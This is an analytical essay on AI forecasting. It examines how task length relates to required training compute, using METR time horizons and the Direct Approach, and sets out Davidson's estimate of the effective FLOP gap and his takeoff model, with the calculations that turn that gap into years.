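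Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that halving the excess loss under Chinchilla scaling takes about 90 times as much compute, which implies a combined exponent of about 0.154. Halving the excess loss doubles *k*, so imitating a person over twice the length takes almost 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more compute. Ten times the length takes 6.5 OOMs more, or about three million times the compute. This ratio doesn't depend on the slowdown factor, which cancels out, but it depends heavily on the exponent. If halving the excess loss took 50 times the compute, a tenfold increase in length would take 5.6 OOMs more.

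The relationship between compute and *k* that Barnett and Besiroglu call linear is linear only on the logarithmic axes of their chart. Going from 10 seconds to a month would raise the training compute required by 35 orders of magnitude. Over so large a range, the method no longer gives a useful estimate.

The Direct Approach gives an upper bound because a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a person. A program can play excellent Go in a style no human would use, and a model that writes working software with odd variable names would fail the imitation test. Developers can also train a model directly on whether its software works, rather than training it to imitate programmers.

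The difference between two upper bounds is not an upper bound on the gap between the true requirements. If the Direct Approach gives upper bounds of 10²⁸ FLOP for a short task and 10³⁴·⁵ for one ten times as long, a difference of 6.5 OOM, the true requirements could be 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, a gap of 1 OOM, or 10²³ and 10³⁴, a gap of 11.

Barnett and Besiroglu's estimate for transformative AI also depends on guesses. They asked colleagues at Epoch AI how long a model would have to remain convincing, and averaged the answers into a distribution with a 15th percentile of about 3,100 tokens and an 85th of about 142,000. The bound varies by 11 orders of magnitude across that range, and by almost another 10 across their range for the slowdown factor, which runs from about 10 to 289. They proposed to narrow the uncertainty by timing human judges and applying the method to games such as chess and Go, for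 which the actual training compute is known.

### Task length since GPT-4

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that AI can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to how long the tasks took people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

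| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives the first four values, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the last. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20%. A 20% error is about 0.1 OOM, so it matters little over the whole period, but it makes the increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 hard to interpret. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

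From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold, or 2.3 OOMs, in 2.9 years. If training compute grew fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models, it rose by 2.0 OOMs. Better algorithms add 1.4 OOMs if they improved threefold a year and 2.9 if tenfold. Effective compute therefore rose by 3.4 to 4.9 OOMs, or 1.5 to 2.1 OOMs for each tenfold increase in task length. These estimates use average trends rather than the actual training compute of the two models.

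At the Direct Approach's rate of 6.5 OOMs, the same improvement would have required 15 OOMs of effective compute. Even if algorithms had improved sixtyfold a year, MIRI's highest estimate, effective compute would have grown by only about 7 OOMs. So models have needed much less extra effective compute to complete longer METR tasks than they would need to imitate people for longer.

Cotra's formula fits the growth in training compute better. If H had to rise in proportion to task length, a 200-fold increase in task length would have required 2.3 OOMs more compute, leaving 1 to 3 OOMs of the growth for larger models and other improvements. But this doesn't confirm her formula, because nobody knows how much of the extra compute went into longer horizons.

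METR's horizon is the time a person would need for the whole task, while Cotra's is the experience a model needs per data point in training, so a model could learn to do 12-hour tasks from data points of a few minutes each. METR's horizon also doesn't measure how long the model itself runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that runs on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model manages a vending-machine business, exceed 20 million tokens although the decisions are simple. Repeated failures can also stretch a task of 20 operations to 80.

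Most of METR's tasks involve software, where a model can test its work by running it. Horizons may differ in law or management, but this is hard to check because, as *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out, few other benchmarks report how long their tasks take people.

### Time horizon as a function of compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled this relationship in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assuming that a model's horizon depends on its effective training compute and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Both METR's horizons and the compute used for research had grown at roughly constant rates since 2019. Under these assumptions, both can grow at constant rates only if the horizon is a power law in effective compute, so that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

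They checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models have nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, which separates the effect of compute from that of better methods. Across about 4 OOMs of compute, a straight line with a slope of 0.454 fitted horizon against compute well on logarithmic axes, so a horizon ten times as long takes 2.2 OOMs more compute.

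The evidence is weaker than the good fit suggests, because Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama they ran METR's tasks directly, but less carefully than METR normally does. The line also flattened somewhat at the top, even after they corrected for some models having too little training data for their size. If the flattening is real, each further tenfold increase in horizon requires a larger multiple of training compute than the last.

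The slope for the Llama and Qwen models conflicts with a simple theory of why horizons grow. Fogelson and colleagues model a task as *n* independent steps, each with a small chance ε of failure. A system then has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 0.69/ε steps, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If the error rate per step fell as slowly as the excess loss in text prediction, a doubling would again take 90 times the compute, and a tenfold increase would take 6.5 OOMs. The Llama and Qwen models took about a third as many OOMs. Their errors on tasks must have fallen faster than their errors in predicting text, perhaps because many of the tokens a model predicts badly don't affect whether the task succeeds.

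Time horizons at the frontier have grown faster than Whitfill and colleagues' central estimates imply. They estimate that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute and their estimate of how horizon grows with compute, that predicts a 44-fold increase in horizon between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. The actual increase was about 200-fold. Algorithms would have had to improve about elevenfold a year to account for all of it, which is within their 95% interval of 2-fold to 37-fold and close to the best guess of tenfold in Epoch AI's newsletter.

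They used the model mainly to ask what happens if compute grows more slowly. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they found that AI with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 rather than 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. They assume that compute is the bottleneck, so the model does not apply if AI can speed up algorithmic research without more compute for experiments.

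### Reinforcement learning and reasoning at run time

Developers now train models with reinforcement learning as well as text prediction. A model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. In text prediction, every token provides feedback, so the horizon is about a second at most. In reinforcement learning, feedback may come only when the task is finished, so the horizon can be as long as the task. Cotra's concern about long horizons therefore applies again to current training methods.

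In a small experiment, *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) found some of the difficulty she had in mind. The researchers trained web-browsing agents that could take up to 5, 10 or 20 actions per task. With 20 actions, it was harder to work out which of them had led to success, and the agents learned more slowly. They recovered after several rounds of training and did better on websites that required exploration, though the difference was small on simpler sites. The researchers addressed the slow learning by starting with short tasks and lengthening them during training. Tasks of 5 to 20 actions provide only weak evidence about month-long work, but this method is one way developers can avoid some of the extra training that long tasks would otherwise need.

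Reasoning at run time might also let a model handle longer tasks without any increase in its training compute. The model can write out intermediate steps, test them and try again before it answers, so it can combine short steps into a long piece of work, as Cotra anticipated in 2020. This moves some of the computation from training to use.

However, Fogelson and colleagues cite an analysis by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, that found sharply diminishing returns to run-time compute on METR's time horizon. Similarly, according to AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, people usually do better on a hard task when they have more time, but an AI system's score levels off if the task is beyond its horizon.

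*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models on 71 long research and engineering tasks. As the models ran for longer, their average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9 out of 100. The share of models still improving on a typical task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last. Models with similar early scores sometimes diverged later, as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did on formal mathematics. Extra running time therefore helps some models much more than others, and what a model learned in training appears to determine how much it benefits.

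### How large a gap task length implies

The size of the gap depends on how long a task AI can handle when it can first do 20% of cognitive work. Nobody has established that length. The table shows the gap for three possible lengths, assuming full automation requires AI that can do tasks lasting a working month of 160 hours.

| Task length at the start | Gap at 1 OOM per tenfold increase | Gap at 2.2 OOMs per tenfold increase |
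|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.0 OOMs | 6.6 OOMs |
| 1 hour | 2.2 OOMs | 4.9 OOMs |
| 12 hours | 1.1 OOMs | 2.5 OOMs |

The middle column uses Cotra's proportional rule, and the last uses the slope from Whitfill and colleagues. If some work requires AI that can manage a task lasting a full working year, the figures in the last column grow by another 2.4 OOMs. A large gap is therefore quite possible on the available evidence, but only if the early tasks are short and the last ones are very long. The second condition is uncertain, because people divide most long projects into shorter pieces and check them along the way. Some short tasks may also be among the last that AI learns to do, for reasons unrelated to their length.

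Reliability could widen the gap further, but only if the jobs automated last need more of it than the jobs automated first. In the model of independent steps, a system that can do 12-hour tasks half the time can do only 10-minute tasks 99% of the time. Raising the 99% horizon to 12 hours would take another 4 OOMs at Whitfill and colleagues' slope. Employers can start with work that somebody checks anyway, such as drafts and routine code, where a system that often fails is still useful. The jobs left until last may include those in which a single mistake would do serious damage and nobody would notice it in time.

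## Davidson's 2023 estimate of the gap

Horizon length is one of eight considerations that Davidson used to estimate the gap, and he gave it little weight because he doubted how useful the concept is. The others include the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3, the brains of chimpanzees, and the trouble firms have in automating half a job. Individually, they suggest gaps of 0.5 to 8 OOMs, and he settled on 4. His published summary gives each consideration only a few lines, but the full reasoning is in the first part of his longer *Takeoff speeds report*, where he ranks the gap second, after the training requirement for AGI, among inputs that are both very important and very uncertain.

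### What the estimate measures

Davidson defines the effective FLOP gap as the ratio between the compute needed to train AI that can perform about 100% of cognitive tasks and the compute needed for 20%, both measured with 2020 algorithms. A task counts only if AI can "readily" perform it, meaning that firms could profitably hand it over within a year. He chose 20% to mark a point where AI has had more than a few isolated successes but has not yet transformed the economy.

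The percentages weight each task by its share of all the pay people earned in 2020. A lawyer who earns $100 an hour and spends 300 hours a year proofreading adds $30,000 to the total for proofreading. The tasks are the smallest steps in a piece of work, so AI that can do 20% of them might do a fifth of everybody's job or the whole of one job in five. Scott Alexander's review, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, describes the starting point as AI that can do 20% of jobs. That is easier to picture, but it leaves out whether firms can use AI for part of a job, which affects the size of the gap.

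Davidson left price out of the definition because he expected it to matter little. A chip that rented for about $1 an hour performed roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so ten of them, for $10 an hour, could match a standard estimate of the brain's computation. He acknowledged that the first AI able to do a valuable task might still be expensive to run.

### Limits set by existing AI

Davidson's upper limit on the gap is the distance from the largest training run to AGI. The largest run he knew of, for Google's language model PaLM, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. His median requirement for AGI was 10³⁶ FLOP. He got this by adding 1 OOM to his reading of Cotra's median, because AGI is a more demanding target than transformative AI. The distance is therefore about 11.5 OOMs.

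He then considered how far existing AI was from the starting point. He thought that even 300 times PaLM's compute, or about 10²⁷ FLOP, would not be enough to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, which leaves a gap of at most 9 OOMs. He based this judgement on papers about scaling and his own experience using GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Davidson also tried a rough extrapolation. Market estimates suggested that the value AI added was doubling about every two years, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew by about 1 OOM over the same period. If the AI of 2022 could readily add $500 billion a year, equivalent to 1% of cognitive tasks, getting to 20% would take a little over four doublings, and so a little over 4 OOMs of training compute. That puts the 20% threshold above 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, at most 7.5 OOMs below AGI. The published summary gives 7.5 OOMs as the distance from PaLM to AGI, which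 appears to be a mistake.

The extrapolation is very sensitive to its first number. Davidson put the AI market at $10–100 billion. Starting from $100 billion, it takes 6.6 doublings to reach the $10 trillion that corresponds to 20% of tasks, which moves the starting point up to about 10³¹ FLOP and limits the gap to 5 OOMs. Starting from $10 billion, the limit is 1.5 OOMs. Market size probably understates what AI adds to output, and Davidson did not know how firms had made the estimates, so neither figure is very reliable. The limit of 9 OOMs therefore rests mainly on his impression of what AI could not yet do.

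It also depends on the AGI requirement. If AGI needed only 10³⁰ FLOP, a starting point above 10²⁷ would leave a gap of less than 3 OOMs. Davidson reverses this argument in his strongest case for a slow transition, where he says that anyone with good evidence for a wide gap could conclude that AGI requires more compute. Both inferences are valid, and choosing between them depends on which of the two numbers has better support. Davidson gave the AGI requirement more weight than any of his other evidence, although it comes from the biological anchors.

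These limits narrow the possible gap from about 12 OOMs to 9. Getting from 9 to 4 took what Alexander calls "hand-wavy considerations".

### Differences between kinds of task

The main reason to expect a wide gap is that AI is much better suited to some tasks than to others. As Davidson explains in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, AI has an advantage where a task resembles its training, examples are plentiful, answers are easier to check than to find, memorized facts help, or mistakes do little harm. This might let AI do 20% of cognitive work while it is still far less capable than people overall. People have often automated large amounts of labour with quite simple methods.

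Davidson used language benchmarks to estimate the size of the gap. The researcher Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated the GPT models' scores to larger training runs. If the scores rise in a straight line, models need about 4 OOMs more compute to pass 90% on the hardest benchmark than on the easiest. If the scores follow an S-shaped curve, they need about 5 OOMs more.

Davidson adjusted this figure in three steps. He left out a text-completion test because it closely resembles what GPT models do in training, which brought the figure to 4 OOMs. He subtracted another OOM because the Chinchilla scaling law had shown how to get more from the same compute. He then added 2, for a result of 5 OOMs, because researchers choose benchmarks that are neither too easy nor too hard for current models, whereas real work varies much more. Nobody had measured how much more it varies, so the data support 3 or 4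 OOMs and the rest is his judgement. Finnveden's extrapolations also omitted the benchmark on which models did worst, and including it might have widened the difference.

Davidson also compared two systems of similar size. AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, has 139 million parameters and took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. GPT-1 has 117 million parameters and took 10¹⁹ FLOP, over 4 OOMs less. Horizon length explains part of the difference, and AlphaStar also learned from noisier data and trained against a league of opponents. If some jobs require reinforcement learning with as much compute as AlphaStar and others require only text prediction, the gap would exceed 4 OOMs, and this could add to the differences among language tasks. Davidson's best guess from all the evidence about different kinds of task was 5 OOMs, and he considered 8 plausible.

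This comparison probably overstates how much compute reinforcement learning needs today. Developers now apply it to models that have already learned much from text, so the models have to learn only the remaining skills by trial and error. But some skills may still need much more trial and error than others.

### Progress within one kind of task

Davidson also considered how quickly AI improves at a single kind of task. GPT-3 used about 100 times as much training compute as GPT-2, with algorithms perhaps three times as efficient, so its effective compute was about 300 times greater, or 2.5 OOMs. From using both models, he guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from doing 20% of language-based work to doing all of it. That makes 5 OOMs, which he lowered to 4 to allow for better scaling. He acknowledged that people may find it hard to judge differences between systems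 much less intelligent than themselves.

The board game Go provides firmer data. Players have Elo ratings based on their game results, and about 2,800 points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world. Each doubling of AlphaGo's training compute added 300 to 700 points, so crossing that range took four to nine doublings, or 1 to 3 OOMs. However, few amateurs earn money from Go. The range from slightly below professional level to the top is about 1,400 points, which takes only 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs.

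A reviewer for Open Philanthropy thought this kind of evidence had little to do with the question. The review, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, is probably by David Schneider-Joseph, since it recommends explaining the gap with Moravec's landscape and Davidson thanks him for that suggestion. AI had already crossed the whole human range in Go before it had started on most other work. In the landscape, the height of one hill doesn't show how much higher the next one is. A range within one domain can also be too wide, because it includes people too unskilled to earn a living in that domain and differences that come from practice.

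This is a strong objection to using Go. It is a weaker objection to comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 because, as Davidson points out, language tasks make up much of cognitive work. His guess from that comparison already covered many different tasks, from drafting letters to checking proofs. But that guess rests on one person's impression of two systems, neither of which could do 20% of the work.

### Brain size and ability

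The evidence for a small gap comes mostly from biology. If a modest increase in brain size makes a large difference to intelligence, a modest increase in training compute might do the same for AI. Davidson converted increases in brain size into increases in training compute in two ways. The first uses Chinchilla scaling, under which a model ten times as large trains on ten times as much data. Each piece of data also takes ten times as much compute to process, so training compute rises 100-fold. The second holds the amount of data fixed, because a larger human brain doesn't get more years of experience, so a tenfold increase in size needs only ten times the compute.

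| Comparison | Assumed difference in brain computation | Gap under Chinchilla scaling | Gap based on lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee and human | 10-fold | 2 OOMs | 1 OOM |
| Rat and human | 1,000-fold | 6 OOMs | 4.5 OOMs |
| Human IQ of 45 and of 155 | 10-fold | 2 OOMs | 1 OOM |

The assumed differences between human and animal brains include an allowance for better "software" in humans. For example, a human brain performs about three times as much computation as a chimpanzee's, and Davidson assumed it was also about three times as efficient. The choice of animal greatly affects the estimate. He found the chimpanzee the more plausible starting point, but thought it possible that rats could do 20% of cognitive tasks if breeders had selected them for it.

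Davidson took the human figures from studies of brain volume and IQ, and concluded that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase equals about 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add about 110 points. He judged that going from an IQ of 45 to 155 would cover the whole gap. If the relevant range is 70 to 125, the gap halves, and with the lifetime-learning conversion it falls to 0.5 OOMs.

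This extrapolates a long way, since healthy adult brains differ in volume by far less than a factor of ten. The reviewer also rejected Chinchilla scaling for comparisons between people. Across species, larger brains take longer to develop. Cats begin to understand that a hidden object still exists at about two weeks, and human infants at about eight months. The pattern is rough, though, because this is eight weeks per billion cortical neurons for cats and two for humans. There is no comparable evidence within a species, so the reviewer would halve the 2-OOM estimate for humans.

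A more serious problem is that AI doesn't have a human mixture of abilities. Calculators easily multiply seven-digit numbers, which nobody with an IQ of 45 can do in their head. The reviewer suggests placing every task on a chart, with the IQ a person would need on one axis and the difficulty for machines, relative to people, on the other. The evidence from brains covers only the first axis. AI has to cover both before it can do everything, so the true gap is probably larger than any estimate based on brains.

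Davidson accepts this point and notes that most of the evidence for a small gap treats intelligence as a single scale and ignores AI's advantages at particular tasks. In the full report he raised his best guesses to about 3 orders of magnitude based on animals and 2 to 3 based on humans, though his published summary gives about 2 for both together.

### The difficulty of automating part of a job

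The gap could also be small because of how firms organize work. For example, preparing a presentation involves research, planning, writing and checking. AI that can write slides from a carefully formatted plan saves little time if somebody must first produce it. Firms might therefore get little from AI until it could do almost the whole job.

Davidson illustrates this with 100 small tasks, of which each job uses 90. Firms can't use AI in a job until it can do 80 of those 90, and AI learns the tasks in random order, so a typical job passes the threshold when AI can do about 89 of the 100. Almost every job becomes partly automatable at around the same time, when AI is already close to doing everything. Davidson counts a task as one AI can "readily" perform only if firms could hand it over within a year, so the 20% mark comes late and the gap is small.

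The result depends on the threshold. If firms could use AI once it did 30 of a job's 90 tasks, partial automation would begin when AI had learned a third of all tasks. It also depends on how much jobs have in common, since jobs made up of different tasks would not pass the threshold together. Davidson cites 2018 work by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, which found that most occupations include some tasks suitable for machine learning, few are fully automatable, and firms usually have to redesign jobs to benefit. The need for redesign supports a small gap, but the other two findings are what one would expect if partial automation came well before full automation.

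The reviewer objected to representing slow adoption as a smaller gap. Both shorten the time between AI's first large effects and full automation, but a small gap means that AI learns most tasks in quick succession, whereas with slow adoption it may have learned them over many years while firms were still rearranging their work. The reviewer found it plausible that the delays would shrink towards nothing as AI approached AGI, but wanted Davidson to state and defend that assumption. If he had no good argument for the approximation, the reviewer wanted him to model the delays directly.

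### How Davidson combined the evidence

The full report gives each line of evidence a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Suggested gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for AGI | sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Abilities of existing AI | lowers that limit | 3 |
| Horizon length | more than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Differences between kinds of task | more than 3 OOMs, best guess 5, 8 plausible | 4 |
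| Progress within one kind of task | more than 4 OOMs, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Animal brains | best guess 3 OOMs, 1 plausible | 2 |
| Human brains | best guess 2 to 3 OOMs, 0.5 plausible | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | smaller | 4 |

Davidson says he based his estimate partly on a weighted average from an adjusted version of this table. The table itself gives a similar result, since its five lines with numbers average 4.2 OOMs if horizon length counts as 5 and human brains as 2.5. The difficulty of automating part of a job lowers this slightly, to around his best guess of 4. He said that neither 1 nor 8 OOMs would surprise him.

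Davidson's estimate depends on how much compute AGI requires. If AGI needs only 10³⁰ FLOP, his best guess falls to 2 to 3 OOMs, because the upper limit leaves little room for a wider gap. If it needs 10³⁸ FLOP or more, his best guess rises to 5 to 6 OOMs, because AGI would then probably require long training horizons, while short ones could still produce AI that does valuable work. In the published summary, 4 OOMs is the central input to a simulation that draws the gap and the AGI requirement at random. The simulation discards combinations in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which lowers the median gap to 3.3 OOMs.

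Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, put the median at 3 to 4 OOMs. His arguments for a gap of 1 to 2 OOMs include the large effect of brain size on intelligence, the difficulty of automating just 20% of a job, and "We're close to training AGI!" His arguments for a gap of 4 to 8 OOMs include the variety of tasks in the economy, AI's uneven suitability for them, the much higher cost of training some types of AI, and "We're far from training AGI!" Someone's view of how soon AGI will arrive can therefore determine much of their view of the gap before they look at any evidence about tasks.

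### Whether the figures should be averaged

The reviewer argued that several of Davidson's figures are lower bounds, so he should have used the largest of them instead of averaging them. For example, if one measurement shows that a building is at least 10 metres tall and another shows that it is at least 30, the building is at least 30 metres tall, and the average of 20 is not useful.

Using the weights in the table, removing the evidence about progress within one kind of task, as the reviewer recommended, lowers the average only from 4.2 to 4.0 OOMs. Removing the brain evidence as well raises it to 5. If 5 OOMs is itself a lower bound, the best guess should be higher. The reviewer found the benchmark extrapolations particularly convincing as a lower bound, but they support only 3 or 4 OOMs before Davidson adds more to account for the variety of real work.

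Davidson seems to have revised the report after the review. The reviewer complained that his table gave only a point estimate, about 4 OOMs, for the differences between kinds of task. The table now gives a lower bound of 3, a best guess of 5 and a plausible value of 8, and Davidson warns in the text that estimates from brains and from single domains are too low. He still kept a weight of 3 on progress within one kind of task, and the low figures continue to lower his overall estimate.

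The reviewer also thought that separate sources of difficulty might add up. If the compute needed for language tasks varies by more than 4 OOMs, the compute needed for reinforcement learning tasks varies by a similar amount, and reinforcement learning requires an extra 4 OOMs, then more than 8 OOMs could separate the easiest language task from the hardest reinforcement learning task. The reviewer added that this matters only if people would pay for all of those tasks.

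That sum is wider than the gap Davidson defined, because it starts from the easiest useful task and his gap starts at 20%. Suppose language tasks need between 10²⁸ and 10³² FLOP and the others need between 10³² and 10³⁶. The full range is 8 OOMs, but if AI reaches the 20% mark at 10³⁰ FLOP, Davidson's gap is only 6. His gap still includes the hardest tasks, so if one valuable task needs 10³⁶ FLOP and everything else needs 10³³ or less, that task adds 3 OOMs. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how strictly "about 100%" applies.

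A gap above 8 OOMs would also conflict with Davidson's other estimates. If AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP, AI would have to reach 20% automation below 10²⁸ FLOP, and he thought that threshold was probably higher. But a gap of 5 or 6 OOMs is within his upper limit and allows for the reviewer's point about averaging. His evidence supports a gap of that size better than a gap of 4, unless automating part of a job proves very difficult. Erdil and Besiroglu's claim that such investigations do not usually support large gaps therefore fits Davidson's best guess better than it fits the evidence he gathered for it.

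### Algorithmic advances and the gap

The reviewer thought that if a compute-based model like Davidson's was roughly right, the transition might be slower than Davidson predicted, because the gap was larger. But the reviewer also saw a good chance that the model would fail and that a new algorithmic idea would bring full automation within the decade. The reviewer's example of such an idea was chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before answering. The reviewer considered this a qualitative advance that ordinary measures of algorithmic efficiency could not capture, and "wouldn't be shocked" if another such trick was enough for full automation.

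Davidson's framework leaves little room for this, since it assumes steady progress and treats every new idea as a reduction in the compute required. Outside the model, he estimated about a 6% chance of a substantial jump around the human range, meaning a single advance equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. He said he found the specific arguments for such jumps unconvincing. The two of them therefore disagreed mostly about how often research produces large surprises, and evidence about the size of the gap can't settle that.

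Less dramatic advances could also shrink the gap. The reviewer cites Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found that transformers improved faster with scale than the older LSTM design. Above the point where the two performed equally well, increasing a transformer's training compute by 1 OOM improved it as much as 1.18 OOMs improved an LSTM. A gap of 4 OOMs measured with LSTMs would therefore be 3.4 OOMs with transformers. The reviewer thought that advances of this size might come every five to ten years. Three more with the same effect on scaling would reduce Davidson's gap of 4 OOMs to 2.4, and a gap of 8 to 4.9.

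## How Davidson's model turns the gap into years

A gap of 4 OOMs could take less than two years to cross or more than ten, depending on how fast effective compute grows. Davidson estimated that growth rate with a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model, which Epoch AI turned into code. He defines "takeoff" as the time between AI being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to automate all of them, and the simulation's median is about three years. He enters the size of the gap as an assumption, so the result isn't evidence that the gap is small. The model can show how much a given gap matters once investment rises and AI starts to speed up its own development.

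*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Davidson's main addition to Cotra's method was to let AI automate part of the research that improves AI.

### Growth from investment

Each step of the simulation starts with the effective compute of the largest training run, which is the product of spending, computation per dollar, and the efficiency of the training algorithms (which Davidson calls "software"). The program converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can automate, then calculates how much each of the three factors grows before the next step.

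Davidson expected investment to rise sharply once firms and governments saw what AI was worth. He calls this moment "wake up" and assumes it comes when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which would be worth about $3 trillion a year. Before then, research spending in the model grows at its existing rate. He concedes that he did not model anyone's reasons for investing, and he calls his investment assumptions "hacky".

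| Factor | Assumption after wake-up | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Software | cumulative research spending grows 25% a year, and each doubling of it gives 1.25 doublings of efficiency | 0.14 |
| Computation per dollar | annual research spending grows 17% a year, and each doubling of the cumulative total gives 5 doublings | 0.10 at first, then more |
| World spending on AI chips | doubles every 3 years | 0.10 |
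| Share of the world's AI chips in the largest run | doubles or triples every year up to a cap | 0.3 to 0.5, then 0 |

The rows for software and hardware come from semi-endogenous growth models. In these models ideas get harder to find, so research spending has to keep growing for progress to continue. If cumulative spending on hardware research grew by 17% a year, computation per dollar would double every 0.8 years. But the cumulative total includes everything firms spent in the past, so after annual spending starts growing faster, the total takes about eight years to reach a growth rate above 10% a year. Davidson therefore expects computation per dollar to double only every three years at first.

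Raising the largest run's share of the world's chips (the last row) can add a lot of compute quickly, but only for a while. In 2023 Davidson thought developers could still raise this share by 3 to 4 OOMs, and that by 2030 only 1 to 2 OOMs of further increase would remain. He describes the share as tripling each year, but also gives a growth rate of 72%, which is roughly a doubling each year under continuous compounding.

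The first three rows add up to 0.34 OOMs a year. Davidson uses 0.4, which fits with hardware progress getting faster. If the rising share of chips supplies 1 OOM of a 4-OOM gap, the other 3 OOMs take 7.5 years at that rate, which he rounds to 8. Halving the gap to 2 OOMs would cut the time by about two-thirds, to two to three years, because the rising share would still supply 1 OOM.

### The effect of automating part of the work

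The eight-year figure assumes that nobody uses the new AI. To account for the effects of using it, Davidson borrowed a model of automation from growth economics. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of the simulation is three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines the output of many tasks, and a parameter, ρ, sets how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Davidson's best guess is ρ = −0.5, so tasks are poor substitutes for each other.

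In a simplified case without machinery, people divide their time equally among all tasks until AI takes over a share x of them. The displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, which then get 1/(1 − x) times as much labour as before. If AI produces as much per task as these workers now do, total output rises by the same factor. If firms run far more AI than that, output rises further, up to a limit set by the tasks that people still do:

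smallest increase = 1/(1 − x)

largest increase = [1/(1 − x)]^(1 − 1/ρ)

The second formula follows from how the production function combines tasks. The function raises the output of each task to the power ρ, averages the results, and raises the average to the power 1/ρ. Because ρ is negative, a task that AI does in unlimited quantity contributes nothing to the average, which leaves only the human share of tasks, 1 − x. Each human task has an output of 1/(1 − x), so the average is (1 − x) × [1/(1 − x)]^ρ. Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives the formula, in which the exponent is 3 when ρ = −0.5.

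Suppose AI automates half of all tasks. People then spend twice as long on each remaining task, so output at least doubles. Output rises 4.6-fold if AI produces ten times as much per task as people do, and 6.6-fold if it produces a hundred times as much. The increase cannot exceed 8-fold, however much AI is added.

| Share automated | Smallest increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 2-fold |
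| 50% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 64-fold |

The full model adds tasks done by machines and equipment, which neither people nor AI can do. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no extra equipment would raise world output about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the scarce equipment is chips for running experiments.

The same formulas apply to research, and Davidson expected AI to automate AI research somewhat sooner than the rest of the economy. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guessed that when AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it will have automated 20% to 40% of those in AI research and sped up that research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. The smallest speedups the formula allows for 20% and 40% automation are close to these, at 1.25 and 1.67, so he was not relying on abundant,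 cheap AI labour at that stage.

In Davidson's simulations, automation makes crossing the gap about 2.5 times as fast. A rough calculation gives the same factor. If the automated share of research, x, rises evenly from 20% to 100% across the gap, and AI speeds up progress only by the minimum, 1/(1 − x), then each stretch of the gap takes 1 − x times as long as it would without automation. The average of 1 − x is 0.4, so the whole crossing takes two-fifths as long. This calculation leaves out the extra output from running many copies of the AI, which would shorten the time, and the growing difficulty of research, which would lengthen it.

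Automating a task also takes enough chips to run the AI, but the simulation rarely has too few. A training run of 10³⁶ FLOP spread over 10⁷ seconds needs hardware that performs 10²⁹ FLOP per second. If one AGI needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run, the same hardware could run ten trillion copies. Davidson therefore thought developers might get by with a smaller training run if they ran the AI for longer on each task. He estimated that this could lower the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, and found that it made his best-guess date about five years earlier.

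### From eight years to three

Davidson's headline figures fall from 8 years to 5 and then to 3. The complete sequence goes up before it comes down.

| Calculation | Takeoff |
|---|---|
| 4 OOMs divided by 0.5 OOMs a year | 8 years |
| Full model without AI automation | 12 years |
| Full model with AI automation | 5 years |
| Median of many runs, after removing combinations that today's AI rules out | 4 years |
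| The same, allowing for research to be easier to automate | 3 years |

The increase to 12 years comes from bottlenecks that the simple division leaves out, such as the time it takes to turn a better chip design into a working factory. AI automation then cuts the 12 years to 5, so the result depends more on automation than comparing 8 with 5 suggests. For readers who doubt that AI will speed up research much, 12 years is the better starting point.

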